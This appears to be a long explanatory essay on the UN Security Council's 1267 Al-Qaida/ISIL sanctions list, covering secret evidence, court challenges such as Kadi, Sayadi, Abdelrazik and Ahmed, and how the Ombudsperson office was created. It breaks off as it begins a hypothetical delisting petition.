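# The UN 1267 Ombudsperson and the legitimacy of sanctions based on secret evidence

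## The UN terrorist list and why its evidence is secret

The 1267 list is the United Nations Security Council's list of individuals and organisations associated with Al-Qaida and ISIL (also known as Islamic State or Da'esh). It is named after resolution 1267, which the Council adopted in 1999. Every UN member state must freeze the assets of those listed, bar them from its territory and prevent them from obtaining arms. A sanctions committee of all 15 Council members (the Committee) adds and removes names, often based on intelligence that the person concerned never sees.

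In 2008 courts began to strike down the European and national measures that implemented the list. The Council responded in December 2009 by creating the Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal. The office was meant to solve a problem that any international body will face if it acts against someone on intelligence it cannot publish. A body with the power to halt the training of a dangerous AI system could well be in that position.

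### What the sanctions do

In January 2002, the UN Security Council combined the three measures in *Resolution 1390 (2002)*, which required all states to freeze the funds and economic resources of people on the list, refuse them entry or transit, and stop the supply of arms and related technical advice to them. Under *Resolution 1333 (2000)*, states must also ensure that nobody in their territory makes money available to a listed person, directly or indirectly, so an employer who pays wages to someone on the list may be breaking the law. Later resolutions let states release money for basic needs.

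The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) describe the sanctions as preventive and do not require a criminal charge or conviction before the Committee places a name on the list. A listing does not expire after a fixed term.

The UN has no banks or border guards of its own, so it relies on national governments to enforce its sanctions. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter duties priority over their other treaties. On the face of the Charter, then, a government that has promised in a human rights treaty to give people a hearing before it takes their property must still freeze their assets first. Genser and Barth (2010), in *When Due Process Concerns Become Dangerous*, pointed out that this demands a lot of states with strong traditions of protecting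 such rights, since they may have to act against their own citizens and close their courts to them. Because the sanctions take effect through domestic or EU law, judges in Luxembourg or London can rule on the regulation under which a local bank blocks an account, even though they have no power over the Security Council.

### How the list grew

The regime originally targeted the Taliban, the rulers of Afghanistan, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden. The United States had indicted him for the August 1998 bombings of its embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. The UN Security Council, in *Security Council resolution 1267 (1999) on the situation in Afghanistan*, demanded that the Taliban hand him over. If they refused, all states were to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft from 14 November 1999. The Council also committed to ending the measures once the Taliban complied. The Taliban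 therefore knew exactly what would lift the sanctions, unlike most of the people the Committee later listed individually.

Sanctions on named people looked like a humane reform. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) recount in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* that diplomats turned to them because the comprehensive embargo on Iraq in the 1990s had harmed ordinary Iraqis so badly. Officials expected the targets to be political figures, and a senior UN official later admitted that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

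The first individual designation, of the Taliban's leader Mullah Omar in April 2000, fitted that expectation. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze in resolution 1333 to bin Laden, Al-Qaida and "individuals and entities associated with him", and asked the Committee to keep a list of them based on information from states and regional organisations. Listing people for their associations rather than their office required a different kind of proof. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Afghanistan Designates Further Individuals, Financial Entities* (2001), a press release of 25 January, contains both kinds of listing. Its first part names dozens of Taliban ministers, governors and diplomats with their posts, which anyone could check. The second part names bin Laden and nine others. The entry for one of them, Saqar al-Jadawi, gives an approximate year of birth, two presumed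 nationalities and the description "Aide to UBL". The entry for another, Ahmad Sa'id al-Kadr, gives a birth date, a birthplace and two presumed nationalities, but no reason for the listing.

The list grew quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 6 October the Committee added Al-Qaida and other names, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Afghanistan Issues List Pursuant to Paragraph 8 (c)*, and it added another batch later that month. The October additions included Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose lawsuits later called the whole system into question. However, a monitoring group told the UN Security Council (2002) that states had detained hundreds of Al-Qaida and Taliban operatives but had put only a few of them on the UN list, preferring to pass national lists to one another.

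Genser and Barth counted more than 500 names that had appeared on the list by early 2010. In June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate sanctions regime, and in 2015 it widened the listing criteria to cover associates of ISIL (UN Security Council, 2020). In November 2025 the list held 252 individuals and 89 entities. Because the Taliban names had left as a group, the difference between those totals and the earlier 500 does not show how many people won removal by arguing their case. The Committee added two men on 26 March 2026, according to two United Nations releases titled *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). The governing text is now the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2734 (2024)*, which passed in June 2024 by 14 votes to none with one abstention.

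### From a proposal to a listing

The government that proposes a name for the list is called the designating state. It should first ask the person's country of residence or nationality for further information, though the March 2023 guidelines ask for this only "to the extent possible". It then fills in a standard form with enough detail for a bank or border officer to identify the right person, and attaches a statement of case. The statement sets out what the person has done, any links to others on the list, and the "nature" of the supporting evidence, such as intelligence, police work, court records or the person's own admissions.

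The word "nature" matters because a state can meet the requirement by stating that it holds intelligence and summarising what the intelligence shows. The Committee undertakes elsewhere in the guidelines to consider requests together with "all supporting evidence", and it is supposed to judge whether the evidence provided shows an association with ISIL or Al-Qaida. But the listing rules give it no power to make a state produce an intercept or name an informant.

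The Chair sends the proposal to all 15 members, who have ten working days to respond. The Committee decides by consensus, so the name goes on the list if no member objects or places a hold in that time. A hold pauses the deadline while a member with doubts asks for more information. Holds normally expire after six months, with a possible extension of three, and the listing then goes through unless a member has turned the hold into an objection. A single objection blocks a name in the Committee, although a member can still take the matter to the full Council. Each of the 15 governments can therefore veto a listing in principle, but to do so on grounds of weak evidence, it must contradict another government's account of intelligence that it may never have seen itself.

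On the day it lists someone, the Committee publishes a short statement of the reasons, called a narrative summary. It prepares the summary with the designating state and the Monitoring Team, a group of UN experts who track the threat and how states apply the sanctions. Within three working days, the UN Secretariat is to write to the countries where the person lives or holds nationality, and those governments must try to tell the person. The person gets no warning before the listing because a warning would give them time to move their money.

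People further from the designating state therefore know less about the case. The state's agencies hold the raw material. Committee members receive the statement of case, including passages the state has marked as confidential to them. Outsiders can request only the passages not marked confidential. The listed person can read the narrative summary and whatever else the state has agreed to release, but might not learn which government made the accusation, because a designating state can ask the Committee to keep its identity secret.

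### Why governments withhold the evidence

States keep the evidence secret for reasons common in intelligence work. A date or phrase in a statement of case can expose an informant or reveal that a service can read a particular channel of communication. Foreign services shared some of the material on condition that it not be passed on. Sharing secrets with the Committee is also risky because its permanent members include the United States, Russia and China, whose intelligence services work against one another, and its ten other seats change hands every two years.

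Another argument for using secret evidence is that sanctions meant to prevent attacks have to reach financiers and organisers before a prosecutor could convict them, when intelligence may be the only evidence available. The Washington Institute's *Al Qaeda and Taliban Sanctions Threatened* acknowledged that the Council might take a designating state's assurances about such information "at face value". It also warned that fear of defeat in court could reduce the list to well-known supporters of Al-Qaida and the Taliban, making it less useful for prevention. It recommended that Council members hold each proposal to the standard their own courts would expect, which it said the United States already did.

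That remedy would probably remove some weak cases, but the government that makes the accusation would still be the one checking it. The accused are often best placed to notice a confused identity or a false report about a bank transfer, but they cannot correct a claim they have not read. Genser and Barth found that the Committee had rarely told its targets the facts behind their listing, and in some cases had not told them that they were on the list.

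The Council made some concessions in resolution 1822 of June 2008. According to the United Nations summary of that resolution, states now had to mark which parts of a statement of case could be made public, and the Committee had to post narrative summaries online and review every existing name by 30 June 2010. Amin ul-Haq was one of the nine men listed alongside bin Laden in January 2001, when the press release described him as bin Laden's security coordinator. The backlog was long, and the Committee published its reasons for listing him almost ten years later, on 10 January 2011, according to the United Nations text of his narrative summary. The summary opens with a formula taken from the resolutions, which gives the type of accusation but very little of the proof: he was associated with Al-Qaida, bin Laden "or the Taliban", for activities that included taking part in financing.

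### Ways off the list before the Ombudsperson

When the Committee made its first designations in 2000, it had no procedure for delisting, or removing a name from the list. A person it had listed by mistake could not apply to anyone to have their name removed.

From 2002, a listed person could ask their country of citizenship or residence to take up their case with the designating state. If the two governments agreed, they could put the request to the Committee. This left no recourse for people whose governments were hostile to them or unwilling to spend diplomatic effort on an alleged terrorist. Genser and Barth, drawing on earlier research by Biersteker and Sue Eckert, noted that the largest failing may have been the requests that never reached the Committee for this reason. Requests that did reach it needed consensus, so one member's objection could keep a name on the list indefinitely,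 just as one objection could have prevented the original listing.

The Council created the Focal Point in resolution 1730 of 19 December 2006, while Kadi's first case was before the European courts. Listed people could write to this office in the UN Secretariat without their government's support. It forwarded each request to the designating state and to the applicant's countries of citizenship and residence. If any of those governments recommended delisting, the request went on the Committee's agenda. If one opposed it, the Focal Point told the Committee. If no Committee member recommended removal within a month, the request counted as rejected.

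This solved the problem of the unwilling home government but changed little else. The Focal Point did not assess the merits of a request; it judged only whether a repeat application contained anything new. Applicants still could not see the evidence or put their case to the Committee, and a government that blocked a removal did not have to explain why. Under the Focal Point's original rules, a name stayed on the list if Committee members said nothing, whereas under the Committee's present listing rules their silence is enough to add one.

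In early 2009, the listing process fell well short of the elements of due process that Biersteker and van den Herik set out. Listed people had a limited right of access, some chance of being notified and, since resolution 1822, a periodic review by the Committee of its own decisions. They had no fair hearing, no independent reviewer and no body that could order their removal. Resolution 1904 of December 2009 created the Ombudsperson to fill some of these gaps.

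### Three senses of legitimacy

Biersteker and van den Herik start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that institutions gain legitimacy by following settled rules and procedures. On that view the Council damages its own authority whenever it ignores due process. The claim is plausible but hard to test as it stands, since authority is not something one can count. Legitimacy becomes easier to study when divided into three things that leave a public record:

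- **Courts uphold the measure.** Judges who examine a national or regional law that carries out a listing leave it in force.
- **Affected parties accept the review.** Listed people bring their complaints to the UN's own procedure and abide by the result, instead of suing or denouncing the procedure as a sham.
- **States apply the sanctions.** Governments freeze the assets, stop the travel, and go on proposing names.

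Biersteker and van den Herik expect the legitimacy and effectiveness of sanctions to rise and fall together, because sanctions work only if national authorities carry them out, and authorities may hesitate to enforce a measure that their courts condemn. In the late 2000s, many diplomats feared that this would happen in Europe and then spread to the rest of the world.

Kadi's case shows that governments can keep applying sanctions even when a court has annulled them and the person they affect rejects the process. In September 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the regulation that froze his assets, but gave the EU three months to repair the defects. The EU sent him further reasons and listed him again the next month. He went back to court, while European governments continued to apply the sanctions.

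People already disagreed about whether the same was true more widely. The Fourth Freedom Forum's December 2009 paper *Patterns of Implementation* reviewed the court challenges and the expert reports of poor compliance, then compared them with the number of names that states submitted each year. It questioned the common assumption that implementation was weakening. But the number of names submitted is a limited measure of implementation, because a few governments can keep proposing names while many others do little to enforce the sanctions.

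## Court judgments before the Ombudsperson began work, 2001 to 2010

Judgments are the most direct evidence of whether courts uphold the measures that carry out a listing, because they record whether a judge accepted a measure and why. They are much weaker evidence of whether states went on applying the sanctions. Each ruling applies within one legal system and usually covers one or two of several hundred listed names, and the main cases all concerned the EU, a European state or Canada.

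The earliest rulings favoured the sanctions. But between September 2008 and January 2010, the EU's highest court, a UN body of human rights experts, a Canadian judge and the UK Supreme Court each ruled against a government or institution that had carried out the sanctions. They relied on different legal grounds, and none of them claimed the power to annul a Security Council resolution.

### The case for obeying the Security Council

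In October 2001 the Committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with substantial financial interests in Europe. The EU froze his funds by copying the Committee's list into a regulation that applied directly in every member state. Kadi went to court in Luxembourg, denying that he had ever supported terrorism. He accepted that nobody could have warned him before the first freeze, but he complained that no authority had let him see or answer the evidence afterwards, and that the EU institutions had not examined it themselves.

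The institutions replied that nothing Kadi told them at a hearing could have changed the result, because they had no power to investigate and no discretion over whose assets to freeze. They added that the Saudi government could take up his case with the Committee if it believed he was innocent.

In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), five judges of the European Court of First Instance dismissed Kadi's claim. They reasoned that the member states already had duties under the UN Charter when they founded the European Economic Community, that its treaty preserved those duties, and that states could not transfer powers they did not have. They concluded that although the EU was not a member of the UN, its founding treaty obliged it to help its members carry out Security Council decisions.

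The court then held that it had no authority to rule, even indirectly, that the Security Council had breached Kadi's rights. Annulling the regulation for breaching those rights would, in substance, have been such a ruling, because the regulation reproduced the Committee's list and left the EU no choice about the names on it.

The court made one exception, for *jus cogens*, the small set of rules in international law, such as the prohibition of torture, from which no state or international body may depart. The freeze passed this undemanding test. The court held that only an arbitrary deprivation of property could breach *jus cogens*, and Kadi still owned his assets and could apply for money for food, rent and medicine. It also held that *jus cogens* did not entitle him to see the evidence once the Council or the Committee considered that international security required secrecy.

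The court acknowledged that Kadi had no real opportunity to contest the facts or the evidence, and that no court could hear his case on the merits because the Security Council had not set one up. His lawyers had written to Saudi Arabia's mission to the UN in March 2002 and never received a reply, but the court treated this as no concern of the EU. It described the freeze as a temporary precaution, although it had already lasted almost four years.

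Switzerland's highest court adopted much the same reasoning on 14 November 2007 in the case of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman of Egyptian origin. Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. Switzerland applied the travel ban and stopped him from crossing its territory, which in effect confined him to the town. Swiss prosecutors had investigated him for more than three years and closed the case in 2005 without bringing charges. The Swiss government still refused to take his name off its own list because it remained on the Committee's.

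The Swiss court held that Article 103 of the Charter gave the Council's resolutions priority over the European Convention on Human Rights and over Swiss constitutional rights. Like the Luxembourg judges, it made an exception only for *jus cogens*, which it held did not include the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy. But it accepted that the UN's delisting procedure fell short of those rights. It told the Swiss government to support Nada's efforts to get off the list and to use whatever exceptions to the travel ban the resolutions allowed. The Committee removed his name in September 2009, and he later won a case against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights.

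Putting the Charter first makes practical sense because an asset freeze works only if nearly every state imposes it. Otherwise, people can move their money to a country that doesn't. If each national court applied its own standard of proof, the most demanding court could open a gap in the sanctions for everyone. But this argument is strong only if someone checks the Committee's decisions. In Kadi's case, the EU referred him to the UN, the UN's procedure referred him to his own government, and his government did not answer.

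### The Kadi appeal

Kadi appealed, as did Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation on the same list. France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that the lower court had claimed too much power for itself, and that European judges could not review the resolutions even against *jus cogens*. The ruling came on 3 September 2008. In the European Court of Justice's *September 2008 ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008), the judges rejected both the lower court's position and the governments' more restrictive one. Their argument had five steps:

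1. The court was reviewing an EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it.
2. Every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, whatever its origin.
3. Those rights require the authorities to tell a person why they have frozen his assets, at the latest as soon as possible afterwards.
4. Without the reasons, the person cannot defend himself and a judge cannot check whether the freeze is lawful.
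5. The EU had never given Kadi or Al Barakaat any evidence against them, so the regulation could not stand as far as it concerned them.

Most of the dispute was about the first two steps. The court based its authority on the EU's founding treaty, which makes the acts of every institution subject to legal review. It held that no international agreement, not even the UN Charter, could remove that review. It added that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law, because the Charter lets states choose how to implement resolutions in their own legal systems. The court also held that even if the Charter had a rank within EU law, it would be above ordinary legislation but below fundamental rights.

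Opponents of review pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights had recently declined to hear complaints about international forces in Kosovo. The European Court of Justice distinguished those cases because they concerned operations attributable to the UN itself, whereas the EU had adopted this regulation and it took effect inside the EU.

The lower court had already stated the best objection to this reasoning. If a regulation leaves no discretion, any fault in it comes from the resolution it implements, so condemning the regulation amounts to condemning the resolution. The appeal court answered this well on jurisdiction, saying that it could decide what EU law required without ruling on the Security Council's powers. Its answer to the practical problem, that states may choose how to implement a resolution, was weaker because they must still freeze the money.

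The European Commission proposed a compromise under which judges would not intervene as long as the UN offered listed people an acceptable hearing. The court replied that the UN's recent reforms came too late to count in this case and would not have been enough anyway. Even with the Focal Point, the process remained diplomatic and gave listed people no real opportunity to assert their rights.

Fifteen months later, the Security Council tried to improve that process by creating the Ombudsperson. The court had not explained what kind of UN procedure, if any, would lead it to defer. But it had said the existing one lacked "the guarantees of judicial protection", which suggested that even a better administrative procedure might fall short. The court faced that question again in Kadi's second case.

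The judges agreed that a first freeze had to come as a surprise, so the EU did not have to give Kadi reasons or a hearing in advance. They also accepted that security or diplomatic concerns could justify withholding some material afterward. But they held that a government could not escape all judicial review by citing terrorism, and that judges would have to find techniques that protected sources and still gave the individual a fair measure of procedural justice. The court cited *Chahal v. United Kingdom*, a 1996 deportation case in which the European Court of Human Rights had made the same point, but did not prescribe a technique.

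The EU had disclosed no evidence at all. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, argued that judges had no right to investigate such evidence and gave the court none. The judges concluded that they could not carry out the review the law required. They found breaches of the right to be heard and the right to an effective remedy and, in Kadi's case, the right to property. They held that freezing a suspected terrorist's money could be proportionate in principle, but that doing so for years without letting him put his case was not.

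The court said the freeze on Kadi's assets might still prove justified on the merits. To prevent him and Al Barakaat from moving their assets, it kept the regulation in force against them for up to three months while the EU repaired its procedure. The regulation continued to apply to everyone else on the list. Kadi won an explanation, but his assets stayed frozen because the EU relisted him within the three months.

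### Two duties at once

European governments now had conflicting legal obligations. The UN Charter required them to freeze the assets of everyone the Committee listed for as long as the name stayed on the list, but EU law forbade this unless they gave the person reasons and a judge could examine the case.

A government could sometimes satisfy both its courts and the UN Charter. If the Committee supplied publishable reasons that stood up in court, the freeze could continue. The conflict became unavoidable when the Committee would not release enough information, or when a judge found the information unconvincing. No government could remove a name from the UN list on its own, so it then had to either keep freezing the money in defiance of its courts or release it in breach of the Charter.

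The duty to give reasons was particularly hard for the EU to meet because the evidence came from the designating state, which was often outside the EU and had no obligation to share its intelligence. The judges could order the EU to give reasons, but they had no power to make the United States or the Committee supply them.

Governments relied on Article 103 of the UN Charter in almost every case. It gives the Charter priority over other treaties but leaves open whether a domestic constitution must give way too. Much of the difference between the 2005 and 2008 rulings arose because the lower court treated the EU's founding treaty as an ordinary treaty, while the Court of Justice treated it as something close to a constitution.

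The surest way to meet both duties was to change the UN's procedure. Belgium, France, Italy and the United Kingdom could press for this because they all sat on the Security Council in 2008, and therefore on the Committee. A fairer delisting process would also help them defend the sanctions in their own courts.

### Belgium and the couple it had named

Seven weeks after the Kadi ruling, the UN Human Rights Committee decided a case in which the state that applied the sanctions had also proposed the names for the sanctions list. The Committee is a body of independent experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and it has no connection with the sanctions committee. Its decisions, called views, carry authority but do not bind states the way a court judgment does.

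Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple in Belgium, were the director and secretary of a charity that the Belgian government described as the European branch of the Global Relief Foundation, an American charity. Belgian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the couple in September 2002. The sanctions committee listed the Foundation in October, and the Belgian government sent the committee the couple's names on 19 November. The committee listed them in January 2003, which froze all their assets and stopped them from travelling. Sayadi lost his job in Belgium and could not take up a job offer from the Red Crescent in Qatar.

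The couple went to a Brussels court, which in February 2005 ordered the government to request their delisting urgently or pay €250 for each day of delay. Belgium complied, but other members of the sanctions committee blocked the request. In December 2005, after more than three years, a judge dismissed the criminal case without charges. Belgium asked again in April 2006 and failed again, although it had managed to get the couple, both Belgian residents, listed within about two months.

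Belgium relied on Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter. It said it had been obliged to supply the names because the sanctions committee expected states to name the leading figures of a listed charity, and that it had since done everything in its power to undo the listing. It argued that a state carrying out its Charter duties cannot incur liability under a treaty that ranks below the Charter.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1472/2006* (2008) rejected this defence with reasoning similar to the Luxembourg court's. The Committee said it could examine Belgium's own acts without passing judgment on the Security Council. It held Belgium responsible for the listing because Belgium had sent the couple's names before hearing them and without waiting for its investigation to finish, whereas other countries had not reported employees of the same charity. It also found that the travel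 ban could not be necessary for public safety, since Belgium had dropped the criminal case and twice asked for the couple's removal from the list. The Committee concluded that Belgium had violated the couple's rights to freedom of movement and to protection against unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation.

The couple lost on other points. The experts held that the sanctions, though severe, did not amount to a criminal charge, so the presumption of innocence did not apply. More surprisingly, they found that the couple had received an effective remedy, since the Brussels court had forced Belgium to seek their delisting. By that standard, a remedy can be effective even if the person's assets stay frozen, whereas the Court of Justice had just required considerably more.

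Several members disagreed with the result or the reasoning. Ruth Wedgwood wrote that the couple were really complaining about the Security Council, and that the experts could not penalise a state for obeying it. Ivan Shearer objected that his colleagues had treated the Covenant as equal to the Charter. He thought it unreasonable to expect Belgium to wait three years for its prosecutors when the danger might have been imminent. Yet he had joined an earlier opinion in the case that condemned the "extravagant powers" the Council had taken for itself. Yuji Iwasawa agreed with the result but criticised the majority for avoiding Article 103.

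Milanovic (2009), in *The Human Rights Committee's Views in Sayadi v. Belgium*, called the decision a missed opportunity and treated the unresolved status of Article 103 as the central issue. The criticism is fair, because the majority relied so heavily on Belgium's haste in proposing the names that its reasoning offers little guidance on a government that merely enforces a listing proposed by someone else, the usual position of most governments. The decision may also have given cautious governments a reason to propose fewer of their own residents.

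The experts told Belgium to do all it could to get the couple removed from the sanctions list, to compensate them and to make its delisting requests public. The sanctions committee removed both names in July 2009. It is hard to tell how much the ruling contributed, since Belgium had been asking for their removal since 2005.

### A Canadian citizen in an embassy

Abousfian Abdelrazik arrived in Canada as a refugee from Sudan in 1990 and became a citizen in 1995. He went back in 2003 to visit his sick mother. Sudanese authorities detained him twice, for about 20 months in total, and he says they tortured him. Canadian intelligence officers questioned him during the first detention. In July 2005 Sudan's justice ministry cleared him of any link to Al-Qaida. The US Treasury accused him of high-level ties to the group on 20 July 2006, and the Committee put him on the 1267 list on 31 July.

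In November 2007 Canada's intelligence service reported that it had no current substantial information on Abdelrazik, and the federal police had found nothing current to suggest criminal activity. The Canadian government forwarded his request for delisting, but the Committee refused it the next month without giving reasons. From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum, which had to get the Committee's clearance to give him $400 a month in food and other help, plus a loan of $100.

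Canada had repeatedly promised Abdelrazik an emergency passport if he could show a paid ticket home. He obtained a ticket for 3 April 2009. About two hours before the flight, the foreign minister refused the passport in a one-sentence letter. The government told the court that it had not violated his rights and that the UN travel ban was keeping him out of Canada.

In *Abdelrazik v. Minister of Foreign Affairs and Attorney General of Canada*, decided on 4 June 2009, Justice Russel Zinn of the Federal Court of Canada held that the government had breached Abdelrazik's constitutional right as a citizen to enter Canada. The UN travel ban expressly states that no country has to refuse entry to its own nationals. The government argued that he would still have to cross other countries to get home, but Zinn refused to read the resolution in a way that would make this exception useless. He ordered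 the government to bring Abdelrazik back and kept control of the case to make sure it did.

Zinn's remarks about the UN procedure are among the harshest by any judge. He called it a denial of basic legal remedies and compared Abdelrazik to Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities prosecute without naming his crime. The delisting rules expected an applicant to explain why he no longer met the criteria, which made little sense for a man who said he had never met them and did not know what he was supposed to have done. Zinn also wrote, "The accuser is also the judge." He thought it reasonable to infer that the United States had proposed Abdelrazik's name. If so, a government that had accused him also had a vote on whether to remove him from the list.

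Abdelrazik won because Canada had withheld a passport that the sanctions allowed it to issue, not because of these criticisms. Zinn therefore did not have to choose between Canada's constitution and the UN Charter. The case is better evidence of how a government could use the list as an excuse than of a conflict between two legal duties.

The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Abdelrazik Set to Return to Canada as Government Retreats from Confrontation* (2009) reported that the government had decided not to contest the case further. Abdelrazik flew home at the end of June, but he remained on the list and his assets stayed frozen.

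### The UK Supreme Court and *Ahmed*

The UK Supreme Court gave its judgment in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* on 27 January 2010. The case concerned two government orders, only one of which dealt with the 1267 list, though accounts often describe it as a ruling on that list. The Terrorism Order carried out resolution 1373, which requires states to freeze terrorist funds but lets them choose the targets. Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and two other men challenged it after the Treasury froze their assets on suspicion. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order automatically froze the assets of everyone on the 1267 list. Mohammed al-Ghabra, whom the Committee had listed at Britain's request, challenged that order, as did Hani El Sayed Sabaei Youssef, an Egyptian living in London whom the courts called Hay.

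Hay's case shows how little control a government could have over a listing it had to enforce. The Committee had listed him in 2005. By mid-2009 Britain had asked the Committee to remove his name, but could not get every member to agree. The Treasury therefore kept his assets frozen. The High Court ruled in his favour in July 2009, and the Treasury appealed.

Ministers had issued both orders without a vote in Parliament. They used the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government do whatever is "necessary or expedient" to carry out the Security Council's sanctions decisions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. The question was whether those general words allowed ministers to take away people's fundamental rights.

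The judges held that Parliament had not authorised the Terrorism Order or the part of the Al-Qaida and Taliban Order that applied to listed people. Under a long-standing principle of English law, Parliament can override basic rights only in clear language, because otherwise its members may not realise what they are agreeing to. The Terrorism Order went beyond what the UN required by letting the Treasury act on reasonable suspicion alone, a test that does not appear in resolution 1373. The provision on listed people failed because it left them with no effective way to challenge their listing before a judge. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, endorsed a lower court judge's description of those affected as "prisoners of the state", who needed official permission for ordinary spending.

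Lord Brown dissented on the 1267 list. The resolutions specified whose assets Britain had to freeze, and he thought Parliament had passed the 1946 Act so that the government could obey such instructions. He shared the main reasoning of the 2005 Kadi judgment, that when the Council leaves a state no choice, a domestic court that objects to the result is objecting to the Council's decision.

The majority's reasoning was in one respect more modest than that of the Court of Justice. The British judges did not rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the House of Lords had held in *Al-Jedda* (2007) that Article 103 could give a Security Council resolution priority over the Convention. They held only that ministers could not impose the freeze by themselves, so Parliament could still impose it through a properly worded statute. Within weeks, Parliament passed emergency legislation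 to restore the freezes made under the Terrorism Order. People on the 1267 list gained little in the meantime, because the EU regulation still applied directly to British banks.

The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson on 17 December 2009, after the hearing in *Ahmed* but before the decision. Lord Hope welcomed the reform but found that people on the list still had no effective judicial remedy. The UN had not yet appointed an Ombudsperson and no one had filed a petition, so he could assess only the terms of the resolution. It allowed the Ombudsperson to gather information and report, but left the power to decide with the Committee.

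## How the Ombudsperson was created and how a petition is decided

In December 2009, the Security Council's permanent members would accept only an Ombudsperson who could report on cases without deciding them. Those five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a Council resolution. In June 2011 they agreed to a second resolution that made the Ombudsperson's advice very hard to reject. That resolution's voting rule still applies.

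### Who pushed for the office

Denmark had proposed an ombudsperson for delisting requests in 2005, the year world leaders meeting at the UN called for "fair and clear procedures" on sanctions lists. In June 2006 Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent the Council an informal paper with four minimum standards. Listed people should have the right to know the reasons for their listing, to put their case to the body that decides, and to get a review by an impartial body that can provide a remedy. The Council should also reconsider each listing from time to time. Also in 2006, Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert of the Watson Institute at Brown University published a white paper on making the lists fairer, the first of what diplomats came to call the Watson reports.

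A group of mostly European governments, known as the like-minded states, pressed the Council to act. In July 2008 the group, which then included Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, proposed an independent panel of experts to advise on delisting. In May 2009 it suggested that the panel make recommendations that the Committee could accept or reject, and raised the idea of a special advocate to discuss confidential information. The second Watson report, in October 2009, compared models ranging from a larger role for the Monitoring Team to a panel of judges, including an ombudsperson who could make recommendations.

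Much of this history comes from *An Ombudsperson in the United Nations Security Council* (Huber and Rodiles, 2012). Huber assisted the Austrian ambassador who chaired the Committee, and Rodiles was legal adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN. They credit Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, all temporary members of the Council in 2009, with far more influence than countries without a veto usually have. In October 2009, for example, the Austrian chair took Committee representatives to Brussels, where it became clear that EU courts might keep annulling the sanctions unless the UN changed its procedure.

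In *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, Lang (2023) studied the office as a substitute for a court, drawing partly on interviews with American and German diplomats involved in the negotiations. The interviews support the view that the smaller countries mattered, but they also suggest that the permanent members settled the central rules among themselves. The evidence about Russia and China is second-hand, since it comes from diplomats negotiating opposite them.

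Britain and France were the strongest supporters of creating the Ombudsperson among the permanent members. The *Kadi* ruling bound them both, and Britain was also waiting for its Supreme Court to decide *Ahmed*. But the United States mattered most, because it had proposed more names for the sanctions list than any other country and led the drafting of the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions.

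The American government was divided over the office. According to Lang, the State Department wanted it to rescue the sanctions and help its European allies. The Treasury, which ran the American asset freezes, was confident in the names it had put forward because they had already passed a domestic process that American courts could review. It did not want the extra work, and it doubted that European judges would accept anything short of full judicial review. State Department officials tried to reassure their colleagues by describing the office as a "focal point on steroids", meaning a stronger version of the focal point, the channel that already forwarded delisting requests.

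The State Department won, and in early December the United States circulated a draft that already included the Ombudsperson. Russia and China saw no reason to limit the Council's powers to satisfy a European court. Russia, like some American officials, also thought a political body should not have to answer to something resembling a court. China had proposed few names, if any, and took less part in the talks. Both eventually went along, and the Council adopted resolution 1904 unanimously on 17 December 2009.

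The permanent members disagreed mainly over whether the Ombudsperson should make recommendations or only "observations". They chose observations, which was less than Denmark and the like-minded states had proposed. Lang concluded from the interviews that the negotiators never considered an international sanctions court.

### How far the Kadi judgment caused it

Denmark proposed an ombudsperson three years before the European Court of Justice's judgment of September 2008, and the like-minded states called for an independent panel two months before it. The Council therefore did not get the idea from the court, but the judgment gave governments with a veto a reason to act.

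Good evidence supports this, some of it from the time. On 4 September 2009 Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the UN, wrote in a diplomatic cable that "bold action" was needed to save the sanctions from criticism and adverse European rulings. When the Council adopted resolution 1904, Rice said publicly that it was meant partly to address the concerns of European courts. The resolution's preamble also notes legal challenges to the sanctions. The diplomats Lang interviewed years later gave the same explanation. They worried mainly that Al-Qaida could move its money through Europe if European courts kept annulling the freezes.

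Kadi's case was not enough by itself. Lang thinks the Bush administration would probably have refused to create the office, so the change of president in January 2009 also mattered. It also helped that the Council already needed a new resolution, because the Monitoring Team's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2009. Huber and Rodiles trace the unease of the European permanent members to 2005, when the lower court in Luxembourg upheld the freeze on Kadi's assets but claimed the right to test it against *jus cogens*.

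The judgment probably explains why the Council acted in 2009 rather than years later. The United States, Russia and China all at first treated the court cases as a problem for Europeans to solve. They would probably not have agreed to let an outsider review their decisions without a ruling that threatened to stop two permanent members from applying the sanctions.

### A petition from start to finish

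Suppose the Committee listed a shopkeeper in Tunis for passing money to an Al-Qaida cell, and he wants to get off the list. The procedure he would follow took its present form in resolution 1989 of June 2011, and annex II of resolution 2734 (2024) keeps the same sequence. *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions*, the third Watson report (Eckert, Biersteker and colleagues, 2012), contains most of the time limits below.

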